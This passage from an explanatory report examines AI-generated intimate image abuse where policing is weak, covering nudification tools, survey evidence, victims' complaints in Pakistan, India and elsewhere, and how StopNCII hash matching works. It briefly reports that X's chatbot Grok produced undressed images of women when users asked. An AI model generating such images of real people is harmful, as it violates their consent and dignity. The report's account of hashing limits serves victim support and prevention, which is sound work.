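# Countering AI-generated intimate image abuse where local policing is weak

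## What is synthetic intimate image abuse, and where can it be interrupted?

Synthetic intimate image abuse is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make a sexual or nude picture or video (a synthetic intimate image) of a real person without their consent. It also includes sharing such an image or threatening to share it. Intimate image abuse is a wider term that covers the same acts whether the image is real or synthetic, such as a man posting a genuine private photograph of his former wife, or a stranger threatening to send a fake one to her employer unless she pays. The fact that an image is fake may not help the victim much. A 15-year-old girl explained why in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the American child-protection charity Thorn: "even though it's not real, they have no way to prove that".

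Newspapers often call this material "deepfake pornography", using the popular word for realistic AI-made pictures, video and sound, "deepfake". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists reject the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies that the person consented and that the material is legitimate. "Child pornography" fell out of professional use for a similar reason, since children cannot consent.

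Separate laws apply when the person in the picture is under 18. Sexual images of children count as child sexual abuse material, and US federal law includes those made with AI. Reports go to specialised bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Not every country's law covers AI-generated material, and in February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, was still urging governments to extend their definitions to include it.

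In many countries, the police and courts lack the laws, skills, money, will or foreign cooperation to act on most cases. This is called weak enforcement. The options for reducing the abuse in these countries depend on how many of the people and companies involved with each image can act without the police.

### From face-swapping to a single photograph

In December 2017, Reddit users were making fake nude pictures of famous women with face-swapping software, usually by putting a celebrity's face on a performer in a pornographic film. This took considerable technical skill, and the results were uneven. By 2019, an app that "undressed" women had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce pictures of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

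In the 2020s, larger image models removed the need for skill. Some are hosted models, which run on a company's servers, so the company sees each request and can refuse it. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A user can adapt, or fine-tune, an open-weight model with a small set of extra images, for example of one woman. Researchers have counted almost 35,000 fine-tuned variants that depict real people on model-sharing sites, and most of them were sexual.

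A nudification tool is an app, website or chatbot that makes a sexual image from a photograph of a clothed person, such as a school yearbook picture. The user only has to upload the photograph, and the image is ready within minutes. Prices start at about a dollar an image, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In December 2025, users of the social network X did this without a separate tool, by replying to women's posts and asking the network's chatbot, Grok, to undress them. The possible victims were once mostly celebrities but now include anyone with a photograph online.

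### How many people say it has happened to them

For adults the widest evidence comes from Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, who surveyed 16,693 people in ten countries in mid-2023. They used the online panels of the polling company YouGov, with quotas for age, gender and region and at least 1,600 respondents per country. The questionnaire listed five things that someone might have done to the respondent since the age of 18:

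- photographed or filmed them nude without permission
- digitally altered an image to show them in a nude or sexual way
- stolen a nude or sexual image
- threatened to share one
- shared one without permission

Some 22.6% reported at least one of the five, and 8.0% reported the altered image, the least common.

The 22.6% figure is weighted by population, so Mexico (29.8%) and the United States (24.2%) raise it; the plain average of the ten national rates is about 19.5%. The question on altered images would also cover ordinary photo edits. An earlier paper led by Umbach, based on the same ten-country survey, put deepfake nude or sexual images at only 1.2%, so the gap cannot be growth over time and probably comes from how the questions were worded. Men reported altered images more often than women did (9.4% against 6.6%), although the tools overwhelmingly target women. Umbach and colleagues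 suggest that women may be less likely to find out, and that extortionists have begun targeting men. Women who did find out reported more harm than men did.

The same survey gives little reason to expect a new criminal offence alone to achieve much. Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland had no dedicated law when the researchers chose which countries to survey, and their rates were 17.6%, 15.0% and 13.6%. Australia, with laws in nearly every jurisdiction, had a rate of 24.5%. Attitudes to nudity and sex education also differ between these countries, so the comparison cannot show what laws achieve. The survey also probably leaves out many countries with weak enforcement, which are of most interest here, because the researchers avoided places where answering might endanger respondents or where they could not refer them to local help.

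Evidence on children extends beyond the mostly rich countries in the adult survey. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within one year. In household surveys in each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. UNICEF then scaled up the national rates using population figures and estimates of how many children are online. *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a UNICEF brief from the same project, covers Brazil, Colombia, Jordan, Pakistan and six other countries. In some of the 11 countries the rate was 1 child in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of at least one percentage point either way.

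In autumn 2024, Thorn surveyed 1,200 people in the United States aged 13 to 20, and 6% of the 724 who were under 18 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In November 2025, 4% of 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said the same, according to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The rate may not have fallen, because with samples of this size chance alone would produce a two-point gap in nearly one comparison out of ten, and the later sample came from volunteers on survey panels, not a random draw. A George Mason University survey with a different design found a much higher rate. More than a third of the 557 Americans aged 13 to 18 in that survey said that someone had made such images of them, as the radio company Audacy reported in *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*.

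Most gaps in self-reported data would make the measured rate too low. Victims cannot report an image they don't know exists. Shame keeps others from reporting, even in an anonymous survey. Thorn recruited minors only through parents or caregivers who gave consent, which probably excluded some children in the most difficult homes. It also found that 13% of teenagers were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake nude of another young person. Police records would be an even worse measure, because 30.9% of adult victims across all five kinds of abuse had told nobody.

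### One picture, from photograph to group chat

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism and state laws, to map 11 kinds of technology that the abuse relies on. An invented example shows where these technologies come in. A classmate of a 20-year-old student in a country with weak enforcement saves a clothed photograph from her social media profile, finds a nudification tool, pays for a fake nude image of her and posts it in a group chat, where other members share it further.

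| Step | Kinds of technology on the map | Who could stop it | Does that need her local police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classmate saves her photograph | None | Hardly anyone, though she could restrict her profile | No |
| Developers train an image model and publish it | Training datasets, generative models, developer platforms | Whoever collects the data, trains the model or stores the files | No |
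| An operator builds a tool on the model | Generative AI interfaces, critical service providers | The operator, or the firms that supply hosting, web addresses and log-ins | No for the suppliers; an arrest takes police where the operator lives |
| The classmate finds the tool | Search engines, advertisement platforms, app stores, deepfake creation communities | The company that runs the search engine, ad system, store or forum | No |
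| He pays | Payment processors | Card companies and payment services | No |
| He posts the picture | Distribution channels | The platform | No to take it down; yes to punish him |
| Others pass it on | Distribution channels | Platforms that recognise the file; in private chats, little more than the members themselves | No to block copies; yes to punish those who share |

The map shows what each kind of technology does, but not how much abuse would end if that link were broken. Breaking some links would do less than it might seem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 52.4% of visits to the ten busiest nudification websites came directly and 25% came through search engines. A search company that dropped these sites would leave most of their current traffic untouched, although some direct visitors presumably first found the site by searching. Many sites also display familiar payment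 logos to look trustworthy but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, where a card company's refusal has no effect.

Abuse is hard to interrupt at the model step because little is known about which models commercial nudification tools use. Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced them, so a developer whose model powers one of these tools may never face a complaint about it.

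The classmate is the one person in the case whom only local institutions can punish. He is also fairly typical. Umbach and colleagues found that most perpetrators of intimate image abuse knew their victim, and that almost half were current or former partners. Weak enforcement therefore leaves the person who chose the victim largely free to do it again. Nearly every supplier he relied on, however, could have acted without police involvement.

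Those suppliers may not act, because few laws require them to. Of 63 US state laws on synthetic intimate images that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly addressed technology companies or developers. Nearly all the others punish individuals, so their effect depends on how well the police enforce them.

### Global products and national police

People can use a nudification website from any country that does not block it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 such sites, of which 163 appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, even though the country has an online safety regulator and recent laws against both making and sharing the images. Only two of the 163 checked that users were adults. Small groups of linked operators run many of the sites. They share hosting and branding, and arrange which jurisdictions they fall under in ways that help them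 evade enforcement.

A police force does not have this reach. Its officers cannot search a server abroad, question an operator there or compel a foreign company to hand over records without help from that country's authorities. In the invented case, the tool, its host, the payment service and the chat platform may all be in different countries, and none may be in the student's own.

The same lack of borders can also help the victim. If a hosting company abroad cuts off the tool entirely, it stops working in her country too, even if nobody there asked for this. A rule that a company applies only in another country does not protect her. Where enforcement is weak, a measure's usefulness therefore depends on where it applies as much as on how strict it is.

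### Displacement, and what a removal count leaves out

Displacement happens when activity moves to another service after a countermeasure instead of stopping. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. Many members moved to a dedicated website, which had over 650,000 users by the time it closed in May 2025. The activity continued despite the ban, though some of that growth came from better technology. In April 2025 Civitai, a site where developers share image models, banned models of real people; users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a rival host. Displacement can also happen within one company. When X limited its chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same model through the chatbot's own website and app.

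Cutting off a tool can reduce abuse even if most of its users move to another. Suppose 10,000 people a month use a tool and its host cuts it off. If 7,000 of them find another and use it as much as before, the abuse falls by 30%. If the replacement is cheaper or better, the abuse may fall by less, or even rise. In each case, the host would report one site removed.

A removal count records what a company did, but doesn't measure how many people still become victims. A platform that removes twice as many images as last year may have improved its detection, or may have had twice as many images to find. A better measure is total visits to all known tools, including new ones, before and after an intervention. The most direct measure is to ask a population the same question at two different times.

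Such surveys would have to be much larger than existing ones. If a measure cut the rate in one of UNICEF's worst-affected countries from 4% of children to 3%, researchers would need to survey roughly 5,300 children in each round to detect the fall reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is about five times the size of UNICEF's national samples.

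## What happens when a victim in a country with weak policing asks for help?

Suppose a friend tells the 20-year-old student that a fake nude picture of her is in the group chat. She can complain to the police, the platform or a helpline, and in principle the case can end in court. Researchers have studied such complaints in Nigeria, Colombia, India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, using workshops, interviews with survivors and helpline records. None of them drew a random sample of victims, so nobody knows what share of complaints succeed. The studies are better at showing where complaints stall.

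### Recognising the abuse and keeping proof

The student knows that the picture is abuse, but other victims may not. *Digital violence, real world harm* (2025) drew on workshops in Nigeria and Colombia with 40 people, among them police officers, policymakers, counsellors and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The participants said that victims often did not recognise what had happened to them as abuse, because online violence had come to seem normal. This is the judgement of professionals who meet victims, and the workshops did not measure how common the problem is. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the British government on the review and summarised it in SecurityBrief Asia's *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse* (2026).

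In Pakistan, officials may not recognise what a woman reports as abuse. The charity Chayn, which supports survivors of abuse, interviewed 64 people in Pakistan and the diaspora, 32 of them survivors, for *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026). A photograph of a woman sitting beside a male classmate can end her education, lead to a forced marriage or, in extreme cases, get her killed. In *Not Just Nudes*, Chayn's shorter version of the research, one NGO worker estimated that about 80% of the cases she saw involved no explicit picture. Typically, a man sent the woman an ordinary photograph of herself and demanded sexual favours, threatening to publish it or make a deepfake from it. The digital rights activist Usama Khilji said in Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025) that a threat to create a deepfake does not fit neatly into any section of Pakistan's cybercrime law.

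Next, the victim needs proof. Chayn's interviewees said officials told women that the evidence would be lost if the platform deleted the picture. A woman who wants a prosecution therefore has to choose between removing the picture and leaving it up while people look at it, which Chayn calls the evidence trap. Most chose removal. Other victims may be unable to save the picture because it is in a private chat they cannot see or a message that disappears after one viewing. The Nigerian and Colombian participants added that some victims share a phone or computer with the abuser, who can then see them asking for help.

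### At the police station

A Pakistani victim can start a complaint online but has to finish it in person at one of the country's 15 cybercrime offices. The helpline manager of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani NGO, told Chayn that the journey might take five hours each way, with no promise that anyone would listen. One survivor's father went almost every week until he ran out of money. The law used to let victims under 18 bring a trusted adult such as a teacher, but they now have to bring an immediate family member, and teenagers often want to keep the matter from those relatives.

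How officers treat her depends on who is on duty. Women told Chayn that officers had flirted with them, asked to meet privately or demanded bribes. A senior official of the Federal Investigation Agency, which ran Pakistan's cybercrime policing until a new agency took over, said junior investigators would dismiss a case if the woman had taken part willingly. He also said the agency never managed to set up a full training system. One woman's husband sent his brothers to the police station ahead of her with a phone full of her photographs, and the police looked at the photographs and refused her complaint. The agency's cybercrime unit then told her it could do nothing without "something very openly sexual", according to Chayn. The student's picture would pass that test, but a fake of her fully dressed and embracing a man might not.

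Some complaints succeed. A woman in Islamabad whose intimate photographs were on pornography sites spent months supplying documents to the same agency, which got the photographs removed and made the perpetrator pay a financial penalty. Members of Chayn's community suggested some of the interviewees, so the group may not be representative of Pakistani victims. But the senior official's account makes it harder to dismiss the complaints about officers as a result of who agreed to talk.

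In India, victims may not get a remedy even where a law covers the abuse. *Make it Real* (2025), a joint report by the Rati Foundation, a Mumbai charity, and Tattle, an Indian group that works on online harm, examined cases from Rati's national helpline, Meri Trustline. By Tattle's summary, the report concluded that existing Indian law can deal with AI-generated content and that the difficulty is getting police and courts to apply it. Legal scholarship reviewed in *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the same provisions vague, slow to enforce and short of remedies for victims. Both accounts predict delay, so the difference matters little to a victim in practice. In one case that the Pulitzer Center describes, police arrested a man in July 2025 over a fake online persona that was built on a real woman and had begun five years earlier. By the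 time of the arrest, pornographic websites had indexed her name.

### Reporting to the platform

Most of Chayn's survivors turned to the platform first, and often they went nowhere else. Humane Intelligence cites a survey in which more than half of the victims who reported an image to a platform heard nothing further. Half of those who got an answer were told that the image broke no rule. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims, argues that badly designed reporting systems cause harm beyond the original abuse.

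Language also makes it harder to get platforms to act. In 2025, Gamage and colleagues held three online workshops with 15 people in Sri Lanka, 22 in India and 12 in Bangladesh, including journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, activists, academics and others who deal with deepfakes in their work. In the Sri Lankan session, a technologist showed that a plainly manipulated political clip in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar English material came down within hours. An Indian fact-checker had sent a platform forensic proof that election content was fake and received an automatic rejection for insufficient evidence.

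Those two examples concern politics and may not fully apply to nude images. Software can recognise nudity without reading text, so language probably matters less for the student's picture than for the caption beneath it or the threat that came with it. Survivors told Chayn that moderation systems caught insults in English but missed the same ones in Urdu. A representative of one large platform told Chayn that automated systems remove child abuse and intimate images before any user sees them 98% of the time. But the company can only count images it eventually found, so this figure doesn't show how many it missed.

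A woman may also have no way to report abuse on an app if she doesn't have an account there. Some platforms decide whether to remove a fake profile by comparing its pictures with those on the victim's real profile, which does not work for women who never post pictures of themselves. Reporting abuse to messaging services is even harder, and participants in the Nigerian and Colombian workshops knew of no effective way to escalate a case to them.

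Rati's caseworkers found a partial workaround. Tattle reports that copyright complaints under US law have often worked better than complaints about gender-based harm. Platforms have a strong reason to act on a copyright complaint, because a company that ignores a valid notice may become liable for the copying. The student could probably file one if the fake was made from a selfie, since the person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright. If a friend took the picture, she would need the friend's help, because the claim depends on who took the photo rather than on what the classmate did to her.

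### What a helpline can do

A helpline handles the parts of the complaint that a frightened person is least able to manage. The caseworker hears what happened, helps save evidence and works out which of the platform's rules the image breaks. Tattle's *Teaching an LLM to Read Platform Policies for Child Safety* (2026) describes Rati caseworkers searching through several platforms' policies, which run to hundreds of pages and change often. Finding the right reporting route can take days. Tattle is now testing whether a language model can find the relevant rule faster.

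The caseworker then escalates. Large platforms let selected NGOs, which they call trusted partners, flag content directly to their staff and skip the ordinary queue. The Digital Rights Foundation is a partner of several platforms, and it told Chayn how differently they behave:

- TikTok answers nearly every request and is the most willing to remove pictures that are harmful in Pakistan but not nude.
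- Meta keeps an active channel, although its automated systems still reject some requests until the helpline explains the context to a named contact.
- YouTube takes a great deal of work, and the staff are unsure whether their special status there has any effect.
- X had a working channel until the company disbanded its advisory bodies, and the helpline now relies on individual contacts, with mixed results.

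These relationships grew out of years of conferences, personal contacts and persistent complaints, so an organisation in another country cannot simply copy them. They may also be lost when a contact leaves the company. A Bangladeshi lawyer told Gamage and colleagues that she and her colleagues could not even begin a removal because there was no platform contact to receive complaints.

The platform also limits what its partners can do. A fake profile of an ordinary woman usually falls outside the scheme unless the helpline can persuade the platform that she is in physical danger. Replies sometimes take a week. The work is unpaid. A former employee of one platform said that the company had kept quiet about the channel to avoid overloading the NGOs or leading them to expect money. The same person guessed that only 2 or 3% of people in Pakistan knew it existed.

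Some helplines can use routes beyond the platforms. Counsellors at Meri Trustline can send a child a single-use secure link for submitting the picture or its web address to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets child sexual abuse images removed, according to IWF's *Meri Trustline*. The Indian police do not have to act first. For adults, helplines can recommend tools that create a hash of the picture and share the hash with participating platforms. A new network of NGOs may widen such access. Its members, which include the Digital Rights Foundation and a Nigerian organisation, plan to share systems, intelligence and tools, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Global network of NGOs created to tackle online image abuse* (2025).

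A helpline with good contacts and steady work can get most of the material it reports taken down. *How intimate image abuse predominantly affects women in the UK* (Revenge Porn Helpline, 2026) gives a takedown rate of 93% for the British service. The rate excludes copies nobody has found, and there is no comparable figure for the Pakistani or Indian helplines.

### What the caseloads show

One Colombian NGO with few staff and little money received over 2,000 requests for help with intimate image abuse, about twice the 1,000 that the state's services handled. This suggests that victims trust the NGO more or find it easier to reach, but it does not show that the NGO solved more cases. Both numbers are small compared with the size of the problem. In a 2024 survey described by Safe Online (2026), 21% of internet-using children in Colombia reported at least one instance of sexual exploitation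 or abuse involving technology in the previous year. That must mean hundreds of thousands of children, though the survey covers many acts besides intimate image abuse.

The Indian records contain the best information on AI. StopVAW's *India*, a summary of *Make it Real*, reports that about 10% of the cases at Meri Trustline now involve AI-manipulated images. DESIblitz notes that this 10% includes altered pictures that are not explicit but still carry a stigma in conservative communities, so the share of synthetic intimate images must be lower. Women were the targets in 92% of the AI cases, compared with 72% of all cases with digital manipulation.

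In most of the helpline's cases involving AI-generated sexual content, the perpetrator and the victim had no previous connection, but in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, most perpetrators of intimate image abuse knew their victim. Both findings could be right, because a stranger has only a woman's public pictures and needs AI to make sexual ones, while an abuser who already has her private pictures does not. But the helpline's cases may overstate the share of strangers, since a helpline hears mainly from people who could not settle the matter themselves, and a victim may think an anonymous account belongs to a stranger when it belongs to a classmate. If most perpetrators in these cases are strangers, they are the kind that weak police forces are worst at finding.

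Workshops have a similar bias. Gamage and colleagues say that their participants were mostly urban professionals, and that rural, elderly and less literate people appear only through others' accounts. These groups may find it even harder to complain, so the workshops probably understate the obstacles they face.

### In court

Dawn reports that Pakistani courts handed down 92 convictions in 1,375 cybercrime cases in 2023, or about 7%. The figures cover every kind of cybercrime, and some of the remaining cases may still be open. Most complaints end well before they reach court. A court needs a formal statement from the victim, who cannot remain anonymous, and the accused learns that she has complained. The Federal Investigation Agency official told Chayn that many women preferred to stop at that point. The other side would promise to delete the material, and the agency would close the case.

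Even a well-known victim with official backing can see her case stall. In December 2024, people spread a sexual video that they falsely claimed showed the television journalist Mona Alam. It was real footage of another woman. The head of the Federal Investigation Agency had the first suspects arrested and their phones seized. He lost his post in February 2025 while the forensic work was still pending, and Alam says the agency then abandoned the case. Meanwhile, the campaign had moved to accounts in Dubai and India with millions of followers. The case would probably have gone no better if the video had been made with AI.

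Some victims choose to avoid the courts. A Pakistani lawyer took one case to a citizens' committee that works alongside the police. There, with his mother present, the boy who had the pictures signed a promise to delete them. One university restricted a student's internet access, confiscated his phone and laptop, and oversaw the deletion of the pictures. Institutions like these can act within days and spare the victim publicity, but they have no power over a stranger, and copies may survive elsewhere.

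### Four kinds of weak enforcement

Some complaints stall because the country has no suitable law, and others because the police cannot trace a suspect, do not want to help, or get no answer from abroad. A country can have several of these problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Weakness | What happens to the complaint | What could help | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
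| No law | The police have no offence to record | A new offence; until then, companies enforcing their own rules | Training officers |
| No forensic skill | Nobody identifies the account | Training, laboratories, tracing by NGOs | A longer prison sentence |
| Hostile officers | The victim withdraws or never comes | Complaints through a women's bureau or an NGO | More police powers |
| No reply from abroad | Investigators know the account but not its owner | Treaties and faster data requests; companies acting where they are based | A stricter local law |

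The victim's country may have no relevant law. Humane Intelligence cites a count in which 110 countries have none, 67 have sufficient laws and 18 have insufficient ones. Chayn gives the same three figures and traces the 110 to the British online-safety charity SWGfL, so both probably cite the same count. "Sufficient" means that a law matches Article 16 of the UN Cybercrime Convention, on sharing intimate images without consent. The United States is among the 18, although its police can demand records directly from most of the big platforms and a Nigerian officer cannot. The count therefore measures the text of laws and is a poor guide to how well they are enforced. It may also overstate how well some countries' laws cover AI-generated images, since UN Women notes that even fewer countries have legislation that specifically covers deepfakes.

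A country can also have a law that doesn't cover the abuse. In The Guardian Nigeria's *Towards strengthening online spaces to curb tech-facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, an activist argues that Nigeria's Cybercrime Act of 2015 needs to cover image-based abuse even where nobody demands money. Britain, Australia, Kenya and Spain have begun a consultation on a model national framework for non-consensual intimate images (NCII) that other countries could adapt, according to SWGfL's *Launching the Global Consultation to Develop a Model National Framework for NCII*.

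Police may lack the forensic skills to identify an abuser. In one Pakistani case, someone was posting a child's photographs from a fake TikTok account, and the police said they could not trace it. The Digital Rights Foundation used its own technical resources to identify the person and gave the name to the authorities. Training might eventually give police these skills. News Agency of Nigeria's *UNODC urges global action against online gender-based violence* reports a three-day workshop in Abuja for police and others. That is a start, but a short course does not provide a laboratory or clear a backlog of seized phones.

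**Hostile officers.** More skilled police would not have helped the woman whose husband's relatives reached the station first. For such cases, the senior Pakistani official proposed another way to report abuse. Punjab's Women's Protection Bureau set up a hotline for women who did not want to approach the police, and it shared responsibility for the cases with the Federal Investigation Agency. The official also wanted the law to let an institution take up a case for a woman who will not come forward.

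In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #39 From Research to Action Cybercrime Justice in Africa*, a forensic analyst with the Zambian police listed encryption and jurisdiction among his main obstacles. He said most African countries have not joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty for police cooperation on cybercrime. The Pakistani official also had trouble getting data from social media companies.

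### When the police are a danger to the victim

Workshop participants in Bangladesh had reason to fear stronger police with wider offences and easier access to data, even though weak enforcement seems to call for them. Gamage and colleagues cite human rights organisations' findings that the authorities used the Digital Security Act of 2018 against journalists and activists. Women journalists and activists are also frequent targets of synthetic intimate images, and the police might use the law against a woman who reported abuse under it.

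Asking for help puts some victims at risk. An activist in Karachi told Chayn that trans people cannot safely approach the Federal Investigation Agency because they may themselves be accused under anti-gay laws. A digital rights advocate who visited one of the agency's cybercrime offices saw stacks of case files with explicit pictures in plain view, where any employee or visitor could have looked at them. Storing more victims' images, or giving officers more access to private accounts, would let a careless or corrupt officer do more harm.

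Still, the people closest to these cases want the state involved. Participants in all three workshops held by Gamage and colleagues ranked legal reform as the most urgent need, and the Bangladeshi group wanted a comprehensive new cyber law with explicit provisions on synthetic abuse. An offence limited to making or sharing a sexual image without consent is harder for officials to misuse than a broad ban on offensive or false content. The Bangladeshi group also asked for encrypted reporting channels for queer, indigenous and rural women. Feminist organisations in Bangladesh already offer legal referrals and practical advice through encrypted channels, which participants considered safer than a formal complaint.

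## What does hash-sharing block, and what gets past it?

Suppose a friend saves the fake picture from the group chat and sends it to the student. Without going to the police or complaining to each platform in turn, the student can turn the picture into a hash, a short code that serves as its fingerprint, and add it to a list that many companies share. Those companies check uploads against the list and can block the picture when it matches. The main list for adults is StopNCII (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images). The British charity SWGfL runs it and developed it with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

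### Exact and perceptual hashes

The kind of hash determines which images the list can catch. An exact, or cryptographic, hash turns a file of any size into a short code. MD5, an old and common one, produces a code of 128 bits. Identical files always get the same code, and different files almost never share one by accident. But any change to a file, such as slight compression by a chat app, produces a completely different code, so the altered copy gets past the list.

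A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives a simplified example in its guide *Perceptual hashing technology*. Software splits the picture into parts, writes one digit for each part that is brighter than average and a different digit for each darker part, and joins them into a 25-digit hash. A shrunken or slightly blurred copy gives almost the same digits, because the bright parts stay bright.

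PDQ, the perceptual hash that Meta built for photographs, is a finer version of this idea. It shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and breaks the grid into 256 wave patterns of light and dark, from broad gradients to fairly fine ripples. Each pattern supplies one bit, which records whether the pattern is stronger or weaker than the median for that picture. To compare two pictures, software counts how many of their 256 bits differ. Under the usual published rule, a difference of 30 bits or fewer is a confident match.

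The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, just as two people who each toss 256 coins will disagree on about half of them. The standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8 bits, so an accidental match would have to fall more than 12 standard deviations below the average. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Real photographs are less random, since many show one pale figure in the middle of a darker room, so accidental matches must be more common than this estimate.

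Suppose the student has hashed the fake and the classmate then uploads one of the pictures below. The distances of 0 and 128 bits follow from how PDQ works, and the others are invented for illustration.

| What he uploads | Bits that differ from her hash | Result at a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | 0 | Match |
| The same fake, resized | 6 | Match |
| The same fake with a large part cropped away | 70 | No match |
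| A new fake from the same photograph, in another pose and setting | 124 | No match |
| A picture of someone else | About 128 | No match |

Two fakes made from one photograph would have more similar PDQ hashes if the tool repainted only the clothes and left the face, pose and background alone, because the images would share much of their light and dark. Some pairs might match. But if the pose and setting change, PDQ cannot tell that both pictures show the same woman.

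StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, for photographs, but it uses MD5 for videos, so trimming or converting a video is enough to get it past the list. This can happen by accident. Many apps compress a video whenever a user sends it, so the copy that a victim saves from a chat may already differ from the file on the abuser's phone. Perceptual hashes for video do exist. One, related to PDQ, resamples a video to 15 frames a second, describes each frame and combines the descriptions into a single code. For now, StopNCII's *FAQ* advises victims to take a few screenshots of the video and hash those too, which protects against stills and the small preview picture but not the video itself.

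### From the victim's phone to the upload filter

A StopNCII case goes through five steps:

1. The student confirms on the website that she is the person in the picture, that she was over 18 in it, and that it shows her nude, partly nude or in a sexual act. Synthetic images qualify.
2. She selects up to 20 files, and the software computes the hashes on her own phone. The pictures never leave it.
3. She chooses a password and receives a case number. StopNCII does not ask for her name.
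4. StopNCII sends the hashes to the participating companies, which check uploads against them. Reddit, for instance, copies the list into its own database at regular intervals and scans live traffic for matches.
5. When an upload matches, the company checks whether it breaks the company's rules and removes or blocks it if so. The student can look up the status of her case, though updates may take three to five days.

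The companies see only codes until somebody uploads the picture. The design keeps the picture away from StopNCII and from companies where it never turns up, but a moderator may look at it after a match.

Hashing mainly helps against future uploads. If a picture is already online, the *FAQ* advises victims to report it to the platform first and then hash it. A victim can withdraw a case later, but companies that already know of the picture may keep blocking it.

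The submission form, *Create Your Case*, excludes the clothed photograph used to make a fake. Even if the student could add it, PDQ would rarely catch the fakes made from it, and a match could just as easily take down the ordinary photograph on her own profile. The form also excludes commercial and professional pictures, so a performer whose paid work appears elsewhere without her agreement has to use other routes, such as copyright.

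People who were under 18 in the picture need a different service, even if they are adults now. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs Take It Down, a hashing tool it encourages people to use even when they know the image has already spread. (An American law with the same name sets a 48-hour deadline for removals.) In Britain, children can use *Report Remove*, which the IWF offers with the children's helpline Childline, and the IWF has the image removed if it is illegal. Specialist bodies also examine child abuse images and compile lists of hashes themselves, so an image can get onto a list even if the child never had a copy. This gives children an advantage over adult victims, since StopNCII began with hashes from victims alone.

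### Stored hashes and blocked uploads

In November 2025 SWGfL announced that StopNCII was protecting two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases (UK Safer Internet Centre, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, 2025). SWGfL had explained the year before, in *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*, that its milestone counted the hashes people had created. "Protecting" overstates this, because a stored hash blocks nothing until somebody tries to upload the picture to a participating service.

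| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | November 2025 | Hashes that people have created |
| 37,772 | August 2025 | Uploads that matched a hash and that a platform confirmed and blocked |
| 268,899 | August 2024 | Images on which Microsoft took action in Bing's image search |

The 37,772 confirmed matches are the best measure of what the scheme has stopped. The list held 1,850,816 hashes at that point, about 49 for every blocked upload. The share of hashes that have ever matched anything may be below 2%, because one picture can match many times.

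That ratio does not mean the scheme has failed. Many people hash a picture because someone has threatened to post it, and some of those threats are never carried out. A man who knows that the large platforms will block a picture may not try to upload it, and no count would include him. The figure may also leave out matches on platforms that do not report their results. The subscription site OnlyFans had to build a separate system to report matches, which took longer than connecting to the list.

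The number may also overstate the benefit, because it counts blocked uploads, and a man whose upload fails can post the same picture on a site that does not take part. Nobody has counted how many men do this.

The Bing figure, from Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024), is seven times the total number of blocked uploads that StopNCII recorded a year later. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. Microsoft was removing pictures from search results, where one picture can appear on many websites. This helps a victim whose employer or relatives search for her name, but the websites could leave the picture up, and anyone with the web address could then still open the page.

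Reddit says the list has widened what it can detect and reduced users' exposure to such images, but neither Reddit's nor Meta's statement for SWGfL's anniversary included a number of matches.

Membership has grown slowly. Facebook and Instagram were early partners when StopNCII began in late 2021, and TikTok and the dating app Bumble joined in December 2022, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). SWGfL's partner list for StopNCII's third anniversary had 12 existing partners, including Reddit, Snap, Threads, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Bing, but Bumble was no longer listed. Bitly, which shortens web links, and Resolver joined that year. Resolver offers image matching to other companies, so it can bring the hash list to platforms that would never join by themselves. The social network Bluesky and two others followed in November 2025. Neither that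 announcement nor the anniversary list includes X, Telegram or WhatsApp.

Google took longer than its main rivals to start using the hashes, and drew criticism for the delay. In September 2025, it promised in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* to begin using them "over the next few months" to find and remove images from search. When reporters asked technology companies in May 2026 to respond to new Ofcom measures, Google listed hash matching among its protections but gave no figures.

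### Britain makes hash matching the norm

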